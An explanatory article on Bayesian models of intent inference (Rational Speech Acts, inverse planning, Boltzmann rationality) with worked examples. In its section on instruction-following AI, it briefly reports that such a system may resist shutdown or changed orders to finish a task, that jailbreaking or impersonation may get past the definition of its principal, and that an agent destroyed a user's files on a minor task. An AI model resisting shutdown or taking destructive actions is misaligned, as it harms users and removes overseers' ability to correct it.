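# Priors and rationality assumptions in Bayesian models of intent inference

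## How a Bayesian interpreter works out what someone meant, and where value judgments could enter

Intent inference means working out the goal or meaning behind what a person said or did. People do it mostly without noticing. For example, a guest remarks that the room is cold, and the host shuts the window. Software does it too, and a wrong guess has consequences once the software can send messages, move money or delete files. The principal is the person whose words or behaviour need interpreting and whom the interpreter should serve.

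A Bayesian interpreter starts with a list of goals the principal might have and a probability for each. It then estimates how likely a person with each goal would be to say or do what the principal said or did, and updates the probabilities accordingly. Two families of models work this way. Rational Speech Acts (RSA) models interpret utterances by assuming that the speaker chose words that were informative and took little effort to produce. Inverse planning interprets actions by running a model of planning backwards from what the person did. Both use the same arithmetic, and *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) combines them in a single calculation. It multiplies the starting probability of a goal by the probability of the instruction under that goal, and then by the probability of each new action under that goal.

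The approach is older than chatbots. *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries* (2013), which David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz wrote at Microsoft in the 1990s, describes Bayesian models that inferred what Office users wanted to know from their typed requests for help. Building them required a lot of expensive user modelling, though Heckerman and Horvitz judged that better answers could justify the cost.

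All these models must start with assumptions about what people tend to want and how they turn those wants into words and actions. Some of these assumptions may be factual estimates. Others may include a judgment about what the principal ought to do, really wants or is owed, and it is often hard to tell the two kinds apart.

### Bayes' rule and a shared folder

The prior is the probability of a goal before the interpreter hears anything. The likelihood is the probability that a person with that goal would have said what the principal said. The posterior is the probability of the goal afterwards, and Bayes' rule makes it proportional to prior times likelihood. For a goal g and an utterance u, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, write the rule as

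P(g | u) = P(u | g) P(g) / Σ P(u | g′) P(g′)

The sum underneath runs over every goal g′ on the list, so that the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to "tidy the shared folder". The manager might want the files reorganised or the old ones deleted. If someone who wants reorganising would use those words with probability 0.3, and someone who wants deletion would use them with probability 0.6, the words alone favour deletion by two to one.

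The interpreter then multiplies each likelihood by a prior. If nine managers in ten want reorganising, the products are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for reorganising and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for deletion, and the posterior for reorganising is 0.27 / 0.33, or about 0.82. With an even prior, the products are 0.15 and 0.30, and the posterior for reorganising drops to 0.33, so the interpreter reads the same sentence from the same manager the opposite way. The reading switches where the prior for reorganising crosses two thirds, and the interpreter can't tell from the sentence which side of two thirds the prior should be on.

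### What the modeller has to choose

Before setting the prior, a designer has to choose the hypothesis space, which is the list of goals the model can consider. If the list holds only "reorganise" and "delete", the model cannot infer that a manager wants the old files archived, however the manager words the request. Everyday requests have more readings than a designer is likely to write down. *GIST-CMTF* (2026), a paper on AI agents that use software tools, points out that "take care of this email" could mean summarising, drafting, sending, archiving, deleting or flagging.

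Ma and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect designers to list every goal in advance, so their system has a language model propose goals during the conversation. The list also includes an "unspecified" goal, for a person with no stated aim. When that goal best explains the person's words, the system treats this as a sign that the real goal is missing and adds candidates. The language model also removes goals that look unlikely or unsafe. This is sensible engineering, but if a principal holds one of the removed goals, the system will infer a different one. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about asking people for their preferences. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, so anyone who picks a few to ask about is already relying on some theory of what people value.

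The interpreter also needs a rationality model, which is the assumed rule that turns goals and beliefs into words or actions. This comes with a set of alternatives, the other things the principal could have said or done. If "delete the old files" was just as easy to type, a manager who wanted deletion would probably have typed it, so the vaguer phrase should be less likely under that goal. But if the model assumes that typing takes a lot of effort, short, vague instructions are likely whatever the principal's goal, and receiving one gives little evidence about what the principal wants.

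The table shows what some of these choices do to the folder example. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Likelihood of the words if the goal is to reorganise | Likelihood if the goal is to delete | Posterior for reorganising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| Even prior | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Even prior, and "delete the old files" was an easy alternative | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
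| Even prior, and the wording has nothing to do with the goal | equal | equal | 0.50 |
| Even prior over three goals, the third being "archive" with likelihood 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The prior does not always matter as much as it does here. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) tested one Bayesian equation with three priors and five likelihoods, and compared the results with people's guesses about somebody's goal. Changing the likelihood affected the fit more than changing the prior did.

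After the inference, the interpreter also has to weigh how bad each possible mistake would be before it acts. Suppose that wrongly deleting files is twenty times as bad as wrongly reorganising them. Under the even prior, deletion is still the likelier reading, at 0.67. But the expected loss from deleting is 0.33 × 20, or about 6.7, against 0.67 for reorganising, so the assistant should not delete them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports a case from November 2026 in which a year of lecture notes was also lost. The agent blamed carelessness, so it probably hadn't misread the goal, but the case shows how much harm a mistake on a minor task can do.

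### Boltzmann rationality

People do not reliably pick the best option, and a model that assumed they did would break at the first slip. The usual remedy is to assume that the principal is Boltzmann-rational: better options are likelier, but none is certain. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the formula as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here c is a choice, E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from it, and β is the rationality parameter (called alpha in RSA models). At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows towards infinity, the probability that the person takes the best option approaches 1. If there are two options whose expected values differ by one unit, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 5.

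The rationality parameter, β, determines how much an interpreter infers from a person's choice of words. With a high β, the interpreter treats an odd turn of phrase as deliberate and therefore informative. With a low β, it treats the phrase as noise and the posterior stays close to the prior, so assigning someone a low β amounts to deciding that their words should not count for much.

The Boltzmann rule has a decent justification. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) considers a person whose choices are imperfect but good enough on average. Of the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses. Each level of tolerated error corresponds to exactly one value of β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the rule is useful but doubt that it is enough, because people depart from the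 best choice in systematic ways. Framing effects and loss aversion push people in particular directions, which a single noise setting cannot express.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a model on people's comparisons between its outputs, the standard practice is to treat β as fixed, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Developers often set it to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers can estimate β only if they already have a reward function to calibrate against. This is because β and the values enter the formula only as a product, so someone with strong preferences who chooses sloppily will behave exactly like someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully.

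### Why it matters for AI that follows instructions

Developers now want their systems to infer intent beyond the literal words. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values so they can use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

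One AI safety argument also relies on intent inference. Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, worries that nobody can specify human values precisely or stably enough to give them to a very capable AI. Herd proposes giving the system the more modest goal of doing what its principal means and checking before acting. Under this plan, nobody has to settle ethics before turning the system on. The principal gives an instruction, looks at the result and gives a new instruction.

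A year later, Herd was less optimistic about how easy this would be, but more convinced that developers would try it. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* lists four strengths of the approach: it is the default if time is short, leaves the builders in control, gives them some ability to correct the system, and lets them order the system to be honest and help with its own alignment. The post then describes four problems.

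- A system whose top priority is the last instruction has a reason to resist shutdown or a change of orders until it has finished. Herd suggests a ranked list of standing instructions, with shutting down on command at the top, and admits that this feels like a clumsy hack.
- Someone has to define who the principal is, and outsiders may get around the definition by impersonation or by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that it slips past the safeguards.
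- The instructions may be foolish or malicious, and the danger grows with the number of people who command such systems.
- Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and nobody can easily predict how those aims will mix with obedience in a system that remembers its own conclusions.

Herd still thinks the approach is probably easier than aligning an AI with human values. The four problems don't include misinterpretation, which Herd sets aside as a difficulty that any alignment target would face.

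In the discussion under the post, one reader challenged this point. The reader argued that people want an assistant to do what they mean rather than what they literally say, and that what they mean depends on their values, so perfect instruction-following may amount to value alignment. Herd agreed that perfect instruction-following would require a perfect grasp of the principal's values, but replied that it doesn't have to be perfect. An instruction-follower can tolerate errors because the principal can explain further, the system can ask questions, and a wrong reading can be corrected on the next turn.

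This reply works well for mistakes that somebody notices in time and can undo, but less well for deleted files. It also depends on the system asking at the right times, which is determined by the same calculation. In the folder example, raising the prior for reorganising to 0.99 gives a posterior of 0.98, so a question would seem a waste of the manager's time. A system with a confident but wrong prior may therefore not ask the question that could have revealed the error.

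Current evidence on whether models ask users what they want is mixed. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a banking chatbot that is told "pay my rent" and immediately pays from the customer's current account, triggering overdraft fees, when the customer had expected a credit-card payment at the end of the month. To test for this kind of failure, they gave four open-weight models 500 generated planning problems in which a simulated person had goals that the AI's instructions left out. None of the models asked a question unprompted. Among the results reported in full, the best performer, Qwen3.5-27B, named all the goals without adding any incorrect ones in 52% of the problems in one domain and 12% in another. Prompting the models to ask questions first helped considerably in some domains. The lack of unprompted questions is somewhat weaker evidence because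 the prompts demanded an immediate answer and there was no live user to ask.

### Three senses of "normative"

Whether the assumptions in these models are value judgments depends on what "normative assumption" means, and writers on the subject use the term in at least three ways.

An assumption can set a standard of rational choice. The Boltzmann formula ranks options by expected value and treats any choice other than the top-ranked one as an error. A model that assumes the manager will pick the clearest available phrase sets a standard of clear speaking. Researchers can use a standard to predict choices without endorsing it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask separately whether maximising expected utility describes how people choose and whether rational agents ought to do it, and they have doubts about both. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality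 as itself a social norm, a script that people learn from those around them. If that is right, describing people as rational is closer to holding them to a local custom than economists tend to suppose.

When the data leave it open, an assumption can also decide what counts as the person's goal and what counts as a mistake. Suppose the manager complains about the cluttered folder every week but never deletes a file. The manager may want the files gone and keep putting it off, or may want to keep them and enjoy complaining. Both accounts fit everything the manager has done. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "normative assumptions" for what an interpreter must assume about goals or decision-making because observation cannot supply it. They prove that a preference for simple explanations cannot replace these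 assumptions, and they compare this to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" without extra premises. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) showed that for one simple kind of user bias, watching actions alone gives no information about whether the bias is there, so the posterior stays at the prior however long the interpreter watches. "Normative" may be a strong word for such assumptions, since there could be a fact about what the manager wants that behaviour does not reveal, and an assumption about a hidden fact is not obviously a value judgment.

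Finally, an assumption can be a moral judgment about how to treat people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want such judgments made openly. They argue that developers should align an assistant with the standards proper to its role as an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should have a say in those standards. Such judgments are easier to miss inside a Bayesian model. For example, a designer might find that people writing in a second language phrase their requests less predictably, and might set a lower rationality parameter for them. This could well make the model's guesses more accurate on average, but the assistant would also give those people's words less weight than a colleague's. That may be unfair to them even if average accuracy improves.

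## How the Rational Speech Acts model interprets an utterance

If a friend reports that Alex ate some of the cookies, most people conclude that Alex left at least one, even though "some" doesn't rule out "all". The philosopher Paul Grice explained this in 1975 by what people expect of one another in conversation. They generally expect speakers to try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and Grice called these expectations the maxims of Quality, Quantity, Relation and Manner. A friend who knew that Alex had eaten them all would have said "all", so "some" suggests that Alex didn't.

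Rational Speech Acts (RSA) models calculate the likelihood in Bayes' rule from a model of a speaker who chooses words for their effect on a listener.

### Three layers of reasoning

The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who takes every utterance to be true and never wonders why anyone said it. For an utterance u and a meaning m (a state of the world that the speaker might want to convey), Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, gives the rule as

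Literal(m | u) ∝ True(u, m) × P(m)

True(u, m) is 1 if utterance u is true in state m and 0 if it is false. The literal listener rules out the states in which u is false and divides the probability among the rest in proportion to their prior probabilities.

Above the literal listener sits a speaker, who knows the true state and chooses words by the Boltzmann rule:

Speaker(u | m) ∝ exp(α × U(u, m)), where U(u, m) = ln Literal(m | u) − cost(u)

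The first part of the utility U is informativeness, which is high when the words would lead the literal listener to the right state. The cost stands for effort, such as extra words or words that are hard to retrieve. Finally, a pragmatic listener hears the utterance and works backwards:

Listener(m | u) ∝ Speaker(u | m) × P(m)

This last listener is the interpreter, and the result is the posterior.

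Grice's maxims are easier to see after a little algebra. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give the literal listener a uniform prior and rewrite the speaker's rule as a product:

Speaker(u | m) ∝ True(u, m) × Informativity(u)^α × Economy(u)^α

The first factor represents Quality and requires that the speaker never say anything false. Informativity represents Quantity and equals one divided by the number of states in which the words are true. Economy represents Manner and falls as the utterance's cost rises. The basic model has no factor for Relation, but an extension described below adds one.

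Alpha appears only on the second and third factors, so a speaker with a low alpha is careless about how much to say and how briefly to say it, but is still always truthful. The model follows Grice in giving truthfulness a special status, though this assumption overestimates how honest people are.

### Alex and the cookies

Degen's worked example has four cookies, so Alex ate 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them, and each state has a prior probability of 0.2. The friend can say "none", "some" or "all". All three have an utterance cost of 0, and alpha is 1.

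A literal listener who hears "some" assigns probability 0.25 to each state from one to four, and one who hears "all" assigns probability 1 to state four.

If Alex ate one, two or three cookies, the friend's only true option is "some". If Alex ate all four, both "some" and "all" are true. "All" would lead the literal listener to the right state with probability 1, and "some" with probability 0.25. With alpha at 1 and no costs, the friend chooses in proportion to these probabilities, saying "all" with probability 1 / 1.25 = 0.8 and "some" with probability 0.2.

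The pragmatic listener now hears "some". For each of the states one, two and three, the prior times the likelihood is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. For four it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. These products add up to 0.64, so the posterior for "all four" is 0.04 / 0.64 = 0.0625, and each of the other three states gets 0.3125. By reasoning about the speaker, the pragmatic listener has lowered the probability of "all four" to a quarter of the 0.25 that the literal listener gave it. The inference "not all" is therefore a matter of degree in this model, whereas on the classical view the listener either draws it or doesn't.

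Now suppose the listener knows that Alex nearly always finishes the plate, and assigns probability 0.9 to "all four" and 0.025 to each other state. (Degen makes the same kind of change, but these numbers are only illustrative.) If the literal listener shares this prior, he assigns 0.92 to "all four" after hearing "some". The friend can then convey that Alex ate everything almost as well with "some" as with "all", and will say "some" 48% of the time when this is true. For the pragmatic listener, "all four" therefore has a weight of 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432, while one, two and three have a combined weight of 0.075. This gives "all four" a posterior probability of 0.432 / 0.507, or about 0.85.

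If the literal listener has a uniform prior instead, the friend chooses words as in the original example and says "some" only 20% of the time when Alex has eaten everything. The posterior for "all four" is then 0.18 / 0.255, or about 0.71.

With the shared prior, raising alpha barely lowers these figures, even though a more careful friend would have said "all". The posterior is still 0.83 at alpha 4, and 0.67 even at 20, the top of the range that Scontras and colleagues report for most published models. Alpha magnifies differences between options, and "some" and "all" hardly differ to a listener who already expects an empty plate. They differ a great deal to the uniform literal listener, so the same change to alpha reverses the reading.

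| Prior of the pragmatic listener | Prior of the literal listener | "All four" after hearing "some", alpha 1 | The same, alpha 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 0.0625 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 on "all four" | The same | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 on "all four" | Uniform | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Published models give the literal listener different priors. Degen's equation uses the prior, while Scontras and colleagues assume a uniform one unless they say otherwise. The web textbook *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework* recommends giving the literal listener a uniform prior whenever the pragmatic listener's prior is not uniform, and says that Frank and Goodman's original 2012 model did this.

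The two versions make different assumptions about the speaker. In the shared version, the friend knows what the listener expects of Alex and relies on it when choosing words. In the uniform version, the friend talks as if the listener had no expectations. A manager who types "tidy the shared folder" probably has little idea what an assistant expects managers to want. A shared-prior model would still assume the manager knows this, so the manager's choice of words would shift the assistant's expectations less.

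Listeners can also doubt their own prior. Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read that somebody threw 15 marbles into a pool and that "some of the marbles sank". Marbles practically always sink, yet readers concluded that some had not. To account for this, Degen and colleagues built a model in which the listener considers whether the situation is abnormal and, if it is, falls back on a uniform prior. This makes the listener more open to surprise, but the modeller has to choose another prior, the probability that the situation is abnormal. In the cookie example, if the listener initially gives an odd day for Alex a probability of 0.5, the probability of "all four" drops from 0.85 to 0.41. If the listener gives an odd day a probability of only 0.1, it drops to 0.75.

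### When the listener also infers the speaker's aims

The basic listener assumes one kind of speaker. In *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), Goodman and Frank describe a more general version, in which the listener works out the state of the world and the type of speaker together:

Listener(m, s | u) ∝ Speaker(u | m, s) × P(m) × P(s)

Here s can stand for anything about speakers that affects their choice of words, such as their aims, their knowledge, their vocabulary or the question they are trying to answer.

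Even in the cookie example, the interpretation of "some" depends on the question being answered. If somebody asked whether Alex ate *any* of the cookies, "some" and "all" are equally good answers when the plate is empty. A truthful friend who knows it is empty will then pick each half the time. With a uniform prior and alpha at 1, the listener who hears "some" now gives "all four" a probability of 0.14 instead of 0.06. If the question was whether Alex ate *all* of them, the probability stays at 0.06. RSA models handle Grice's maxim of Relation this way, by assuming that the speaker tries to be informative only about the question. A listener who doesn't know the question also needs a prior over questions.

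Inferring the question also lets the model handle exaggeration, which the basic version can't handle because its speakers never say anything false. Goodman and Frank use the example of someone who says an electric kettle cost $1,000. If the speaker wants to convey a feeling about the price, the literal listener only has to end up with the right feeling, and "$1,000" conveys it very well. The pragmatic listener knows kettles don't cost $1,000, and concludes that the speaker paid too much and is annoyed about it.

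Politeness calls for a change to the utility itself. In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (2020), Yoon, Tessler and colleagues consider what Ann might say when Bob asks about a poem he has just recited. Their simpler speaker has the utility

U = φ × ln Literal(m | u) + (1 − φ) × E[V(m)] − cost(u)

V(m) is how much Bob would enjoy having written a poem of that quality, averaged over what a literal listener would believe after hearing Ann. The weight φ sets how much Ann cares about informing Bob as opposed to pleasing him. Bob doesn't know φ, so he infers it along with the quality of the poem. "Terrible" is easy for him to interpret, because someone trying to be kind would hardly say it. "Amazing" is harder, because the poem may be wonderful or Ann may just be trying to be kind.

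How far a listener takes a speaker at their word depends heavily on the listener's prior over the speaker's aims. Suppose that the poem is equally likely to be good or bad, that honest speakers tell the truth and that kind speakers always say "good". If half of speakers are kind, hearing "good" raises the probability that the poem is good from 0.50 to 0.67. If nine in ten are kind, the probability rises only to 0.53, and if one in ten are kind, it rises to 0.91. Yoon and colleagues used a uniform prior over φ and made V increase linearly with the poem's rating. They chose both for simplicity and say that both probably vary with culture and context.

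Their full model adds a third aim, self-presentation. Ann considers what Bob will conclude about her, and may want to seem both kind and honest even when she can't be both. To test the model, the researchers asked 202 people in the United States to choose Ann's words for poems and other efforts that deserved from zero to three hearts. They told participants that Ann wanted to be informative, kind or both. When the work deserved no hearts and Ann wanted both, people favoured phrases such as "It wasn't terrible". The model with all three aims accounted for 97% of the variance in people's choices, against 83% for a model with informativeness alone. A comparison that penalised extra flexibility favoured it over the next-best model by a factor of more than 50,000.

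This is good evidence that people want more from talk than to pass on facts, at least when reviewing someone's poem. The fitted weights are less reliable. In the condition where Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, the weight on kindness was 0.46 in the model with two aims. When the researchers added self-presentation as a third aim and fitted the model to the same participants' choices, the weight on kindness fell to 0.11 and the weight on self-presentation was 0.54. The two kindness weights aren't strictly comparable, because wanting to *seem* kind now counts as self-presentation. But as a measure of how kind people are, the weights would give very different answers in the two models.

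### What people want from talk

Goodman and Frank describe the speaker's utility as "what is rewarding for a speaker". In the basic model, the only reward is that the listener comes to believe the truth. Other aims are as easy to express in the utility and can make the same speaker talk very differently.

*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) showed this in simulations of a simple game. A listener picks one of three objects, whose colours and shapes carry points, so that blue might be worth −2 and a circle 1. The speaker knows these values and can send one message about one feature. One speaker's goal was for the listener to have true beliefs, another's was for the listener to pick the best object, and a third's was to maximise the listener's expected points.

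Over all 84 possible sets of three objects, the first speaker told the truth every time, and the listener picked the best object half the time. The second told the truth 33% of the time, and the listener picked the best object 77% of the time. The third was truthful 36% of the time and earned the listener the most points. The last two speakers exaggerated the values of the features that mattered for the current choice, for example by claiming that circles were worth 2. The listener chose well from that set of objects, but its new beliefs worked less well on others. When the third speaker considered a wider range of choices that the listener might face later, it became more truthful.

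An interpreter who assumes the first kind of speaker will take "circles are worth 2" as a fact, while one who assumes the second kind should take it as advice to pick the circle. Ordinary remarks raise the same problem. A manager who calls the shared folder "a disaster" may be describing it or trying to get somebody to tidy it.

Sumers and colleagues also simulated a kind of game that RSA researchers have often used, in which one object is the target and the others are worth nothing. All three speakers behaved identically in this game, so a model's good fit to people's behavior in it is very little evidence of whether they wanted to inform or to influence. In a later paper, *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues argue that this split between beliefs and actions underlies a long dispute over Grice's maxims of truthfulness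 and relevance.

Other researchers have proposed different aims for the speaker. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) measures an utterance by how efficiently it aligns the audience's interpretation with the speaker's intended meaning. In *The alignment model of indirect communication*, Achimova, Franke and Butz (2025) model a speaker who wants to avoid open disagreement with someone whose opinion is uncertain. Their model explains why "I find it interesting" sounds critical after "The election outcome is amazing!" but mildly approving after someone has called the same outcome awful.

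All of these are claims about what people want, which experiments can in principle test, and not necessarily judgments about what people *ought* to want. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) comes closer to making such a judgment, because it replaces the truth term in the speaker's rule with a term that is 1 where a norm allows the speaker to make the statement and 0 where it doesn't. The paper considers two candidate norms of assertion, and the choice between them changes which statements count as possible in which states. The likelihood of an utterance then depends on a rule about what a speaker may properly say. The modeller need not endorse that rule, but the model will give wrong interpretations of any speaker who doesn't follow it.

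Goodman and Frank say that RSA describes listeners' assumption that speakers are rational, which may be optimistic, and that how rational speakers actually are is a separate question. Real speakers are often egocentric, make mistakes and talk under time pressure.

### What the modeller supplies by hand

Like any Bayesian interpreter, an RSA model needs a hypothesis space, a prior, a set of alternatives and a rationality parameter. It also needs utterance costs and a rule for which words are true in which states. The extended models also need a list of aims or questions and a prior over them.

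The choice of alternatives can remove the inference from "some" to "not all" that the model is supposed to explain. With a uniform prior and alpha at 1, if the friend can also say "one", "two" or "three", each meaning exactly that number, then every state has its own precise word. "Some" is then equally unlikely in all of them, and the posterior for "all four" returns to the literal listener's 0.25. If the modeller adds only "some but not all", the posterior for "all four" is 0.13 when the longer phrase has no cost and 0.07 when it has a cost of 2. Degen counts this flexibility as an advantage because researchers can test which set of alternatives best fits people's behaviour. In experiments, people do find "some" less natural for small numbers when number words are available.

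The posterior also depends on how the modeller divides up the states. A modeller could reasonably replace the five cookie counts with three states: none, some but not all, and all. After "some", a uniform prior over these three states gives "all" a posterior of 0.25, compared with 0.0625 under the uniform prior over five. The difference comes entirely from the choice of states, since both priors give each of their states equal probability.

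Researchers can measure some of the inputs. For the model of exaggeration, they asked people how likely various prices were and used the ratings as the prior. In their original experiment, Frank and Goodman told participants that a speaker had used an unknown word for one of three objects and asked them to guess which one. Yoon and colleagues had 51 people judge what words such as "good" and "not terrible" literally mean. Modellers can estimate costs by counting words or syllables, or by looking up how common a word is. Where nobody has measured a prior, Scontras and colleagues suggest using a uniform one or, better, trying several to see whether the conclusions change.

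The alternatives are harder to specify. Scontras and colleagues report that the field has no settled practice for choosing them. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke used language models to generate them. The generated alternatives suited the models of conversation well, but the language models did less well at evaluating alternatives, particularly on formal measures rather than intuitive ones. As with the goals in Ma and colleagues' system, nobody has to write the list in advance, but the list then depends on what the language model generates.

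Alpha is the hardest input to justify. Scontras and colleagues say that there is nothing like word length or frequency to base it on. Experimenters can't easily manipulate it either, because participants who hear that a speaker is irrational may draw other conclusions about what the speaker means. So researchers usually fit alpha to the same behaviour they want to explain. It also trades off against the number of layers of reasoning, so a careful speaker who thinks one step ahead can look much like a less careful one who thinks two steps ahead. If the best fit is a negative alpha, which would mean that people prefer the worse option, Scontras and colleagues take it as a sign that the model has the wrong states or utterances, rather than that people really have this preference.

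## How inverse planning infers goals from actions and instructions

A single action often fits several goals. A chef who sends someone for two eggs may be planning a frittata or a soufflé, and only the next few steps will show which. In inverse planning, the modeller therefore treats each action as part of a plan. The modeller writes a program that can plan, runs it for each candidate goal, and compares the resulting plans with what the person did.

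### From a plan to a goal

The standard description of a planning problem is a Markov decision problem. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for what each action leads to, and a cost for each action. Each state records everything relevant about the situation. The goal is a state the person wants to reach, and the costs stop once they reach it. In golf, the state includes the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and every shot has a cost of 1.

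For each goal g, the planner gives every action a value, Q(s, a, g). This is the cost of taking action a in state s plus the expected cost of getting from there to the goal, with a minus sign in front so that cheaper is better. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a, g))

Bayes' rule turns this around. After n actions, the posterior is

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

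Suppose someone is equally likely to be heading for A or B and can step left or right. Stepping left has a value 1 higher than stepping right if the goal is A, and 1 lower if it is B. The person steps left. If β is 2, someone heading for A would do this with probability 0.88 and someone heading for B with probability 0.12, so the posterior for A is 0.88. If β is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so the posterior for A is only 0.62.

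Each step of this kind multiplies the odds on A by exp(β), so four steps at β = 0.5 change the odds as much as one step at β = 2. The posterior also depends on the prior. If the prior probability of A had been 0.1, one step left would have raised it to 0.45 at β = 2 and to 0.15 at β = 0.5.

### Aliens in mazes

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in this way. They begin with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand and moved on to the next thing. The researchers built a model for each explanation, plus a simple rule of thumb for comparison:

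- The fixed-goal model allows one destination and puts every detour down to noise.
- The changing-goal model lets the person switch destination along the way.
- The subgoal model lets the person visit somewhere else before the final destination.
- The last-move rule ignores the path and picks whatever the person has just moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals. They were told the dot was an intelligent alien on its way to a goal. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien make up to four trips to the same place and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

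The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments. The calculation guards against favouring a model just because it is more flexible.

| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the goal partway | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Guess an earlier goal afterwards | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict the next route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

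No single model of goals did best in every experiment. People allowed for a change of goal when they interpreted a single path, and for a subgoal when they saw the same detour repeatedly. The last-move rule did almost as well as the changing-goal model in the first experiment because the two make similar predictions for most paths. Their predictions differ when the latest moves fit two goals equally well but the earlier path favours one of them, and in those cases people took the earlier path into account.

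Alternatives matter for actions much as they do for words. When a solid wall stood in the way, people thought an alien that went round it was about equally likely to be heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap offering a short cut to B, people who saw the same path thought B much less likely, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap.

The third experiment addressed the problem that a model with enough subgoals can explain any path perfectly. The subgoal model gives complicated goals a lower prior, so it infers a subgoal only when there is good evidence for one. One small detour on the way home could be an accident, but somebody who passes the same corner every day, even from different starting points, probably has a reason to go there. People's predictions followed this logic closely. People inferred a subgoal more readily when the detour was longer and when it recurred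 over several trips.

The fitted values of β show how much an apparent lack of rationality can depend on the goals that a model allows. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people's judgments best with β at 0.5, while the changing-goal model matched the same judgments best with β at 2. Because the fixed-goal model does not allow the goal to change, it can explain a detour only as carelessness, which requires a lower β.

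In the second experiment, the best β for the changing-goal model fell to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest the new cover story may have contributed, because participants learned from it that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. The task was also harder, which could explain the drop equally well.

These experiments are good evidence of how people interpret simple movements, but they don't show that people interpret each other correctly, since nobody checked the guesses against a real person's goals. The researchers also told participants that the dots were intelligent and, in the first two experiments, marked every possible goal on the screen.

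### CLIPS: actions and instructions together

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* combined words and actions from an onlooker's point of view. An assistant has a harder job because it takes part in the events it is trying to interpret. Tan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) for this job and presented it in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*.

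One of their tests is a puzzle in which a person and a robot move around a grid with locked doors, coloured keys and four gems. The person wants one of the gems, and the robot has to work out which one and help the person get it. In one problem, the person takes a few steps and asks for the red key, although there are three red keys on the grid.

CLIPS starts with a uniform prior, so each gem has a probability of 0.25. It then calculates a joint plan for each gem, covering both the person's and the robot's moves. Tan and colleagues assume that the person follows such a plan and expects the robot to do its share. This assumption avoids an endless regress about what the person thinks the robot thinks the person wants. The person's moves follow the Boltzmann rule, and CLIPS also puts a prior on β, so it can infer both what the person wants and how reliably they plan.

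CLIPS models an instruction as a summary of part of the plan. The imagined speaker looks some steps ahead, keeps the important actions, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and mentions a few of them at random. A language model then estimates how likely someone would be to express those actions in the words the robot heard. A request for a red key is likely if the plan has the robot fetching one, and unlikely if the plan needs only blue keys. Because it chooses at random, this speaker is cruder than the one in RSA models, which picks whatever will inform the listener best. A robot running CLIPS therefore learns less from what the person leaves out.

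CLIPS next updates the probability of each gem using the person's moves and words. The joint plan also predicts the robot's moves, but CLIPS treats these as interventions, which means changes that come from outside the person's plan and give no information about the person's goal. If CLIPS counted them as evidence, a robot that had been standing still would conclude that the person wanted something that needed no help. Suppose the robot would stand still with probability 0.9 at each step if the person needed no help, and 0.3 if the person did. After three idle steps, an even prior would become a probability of 0.96 that no help was needed, based only on the robot's own inactivity.

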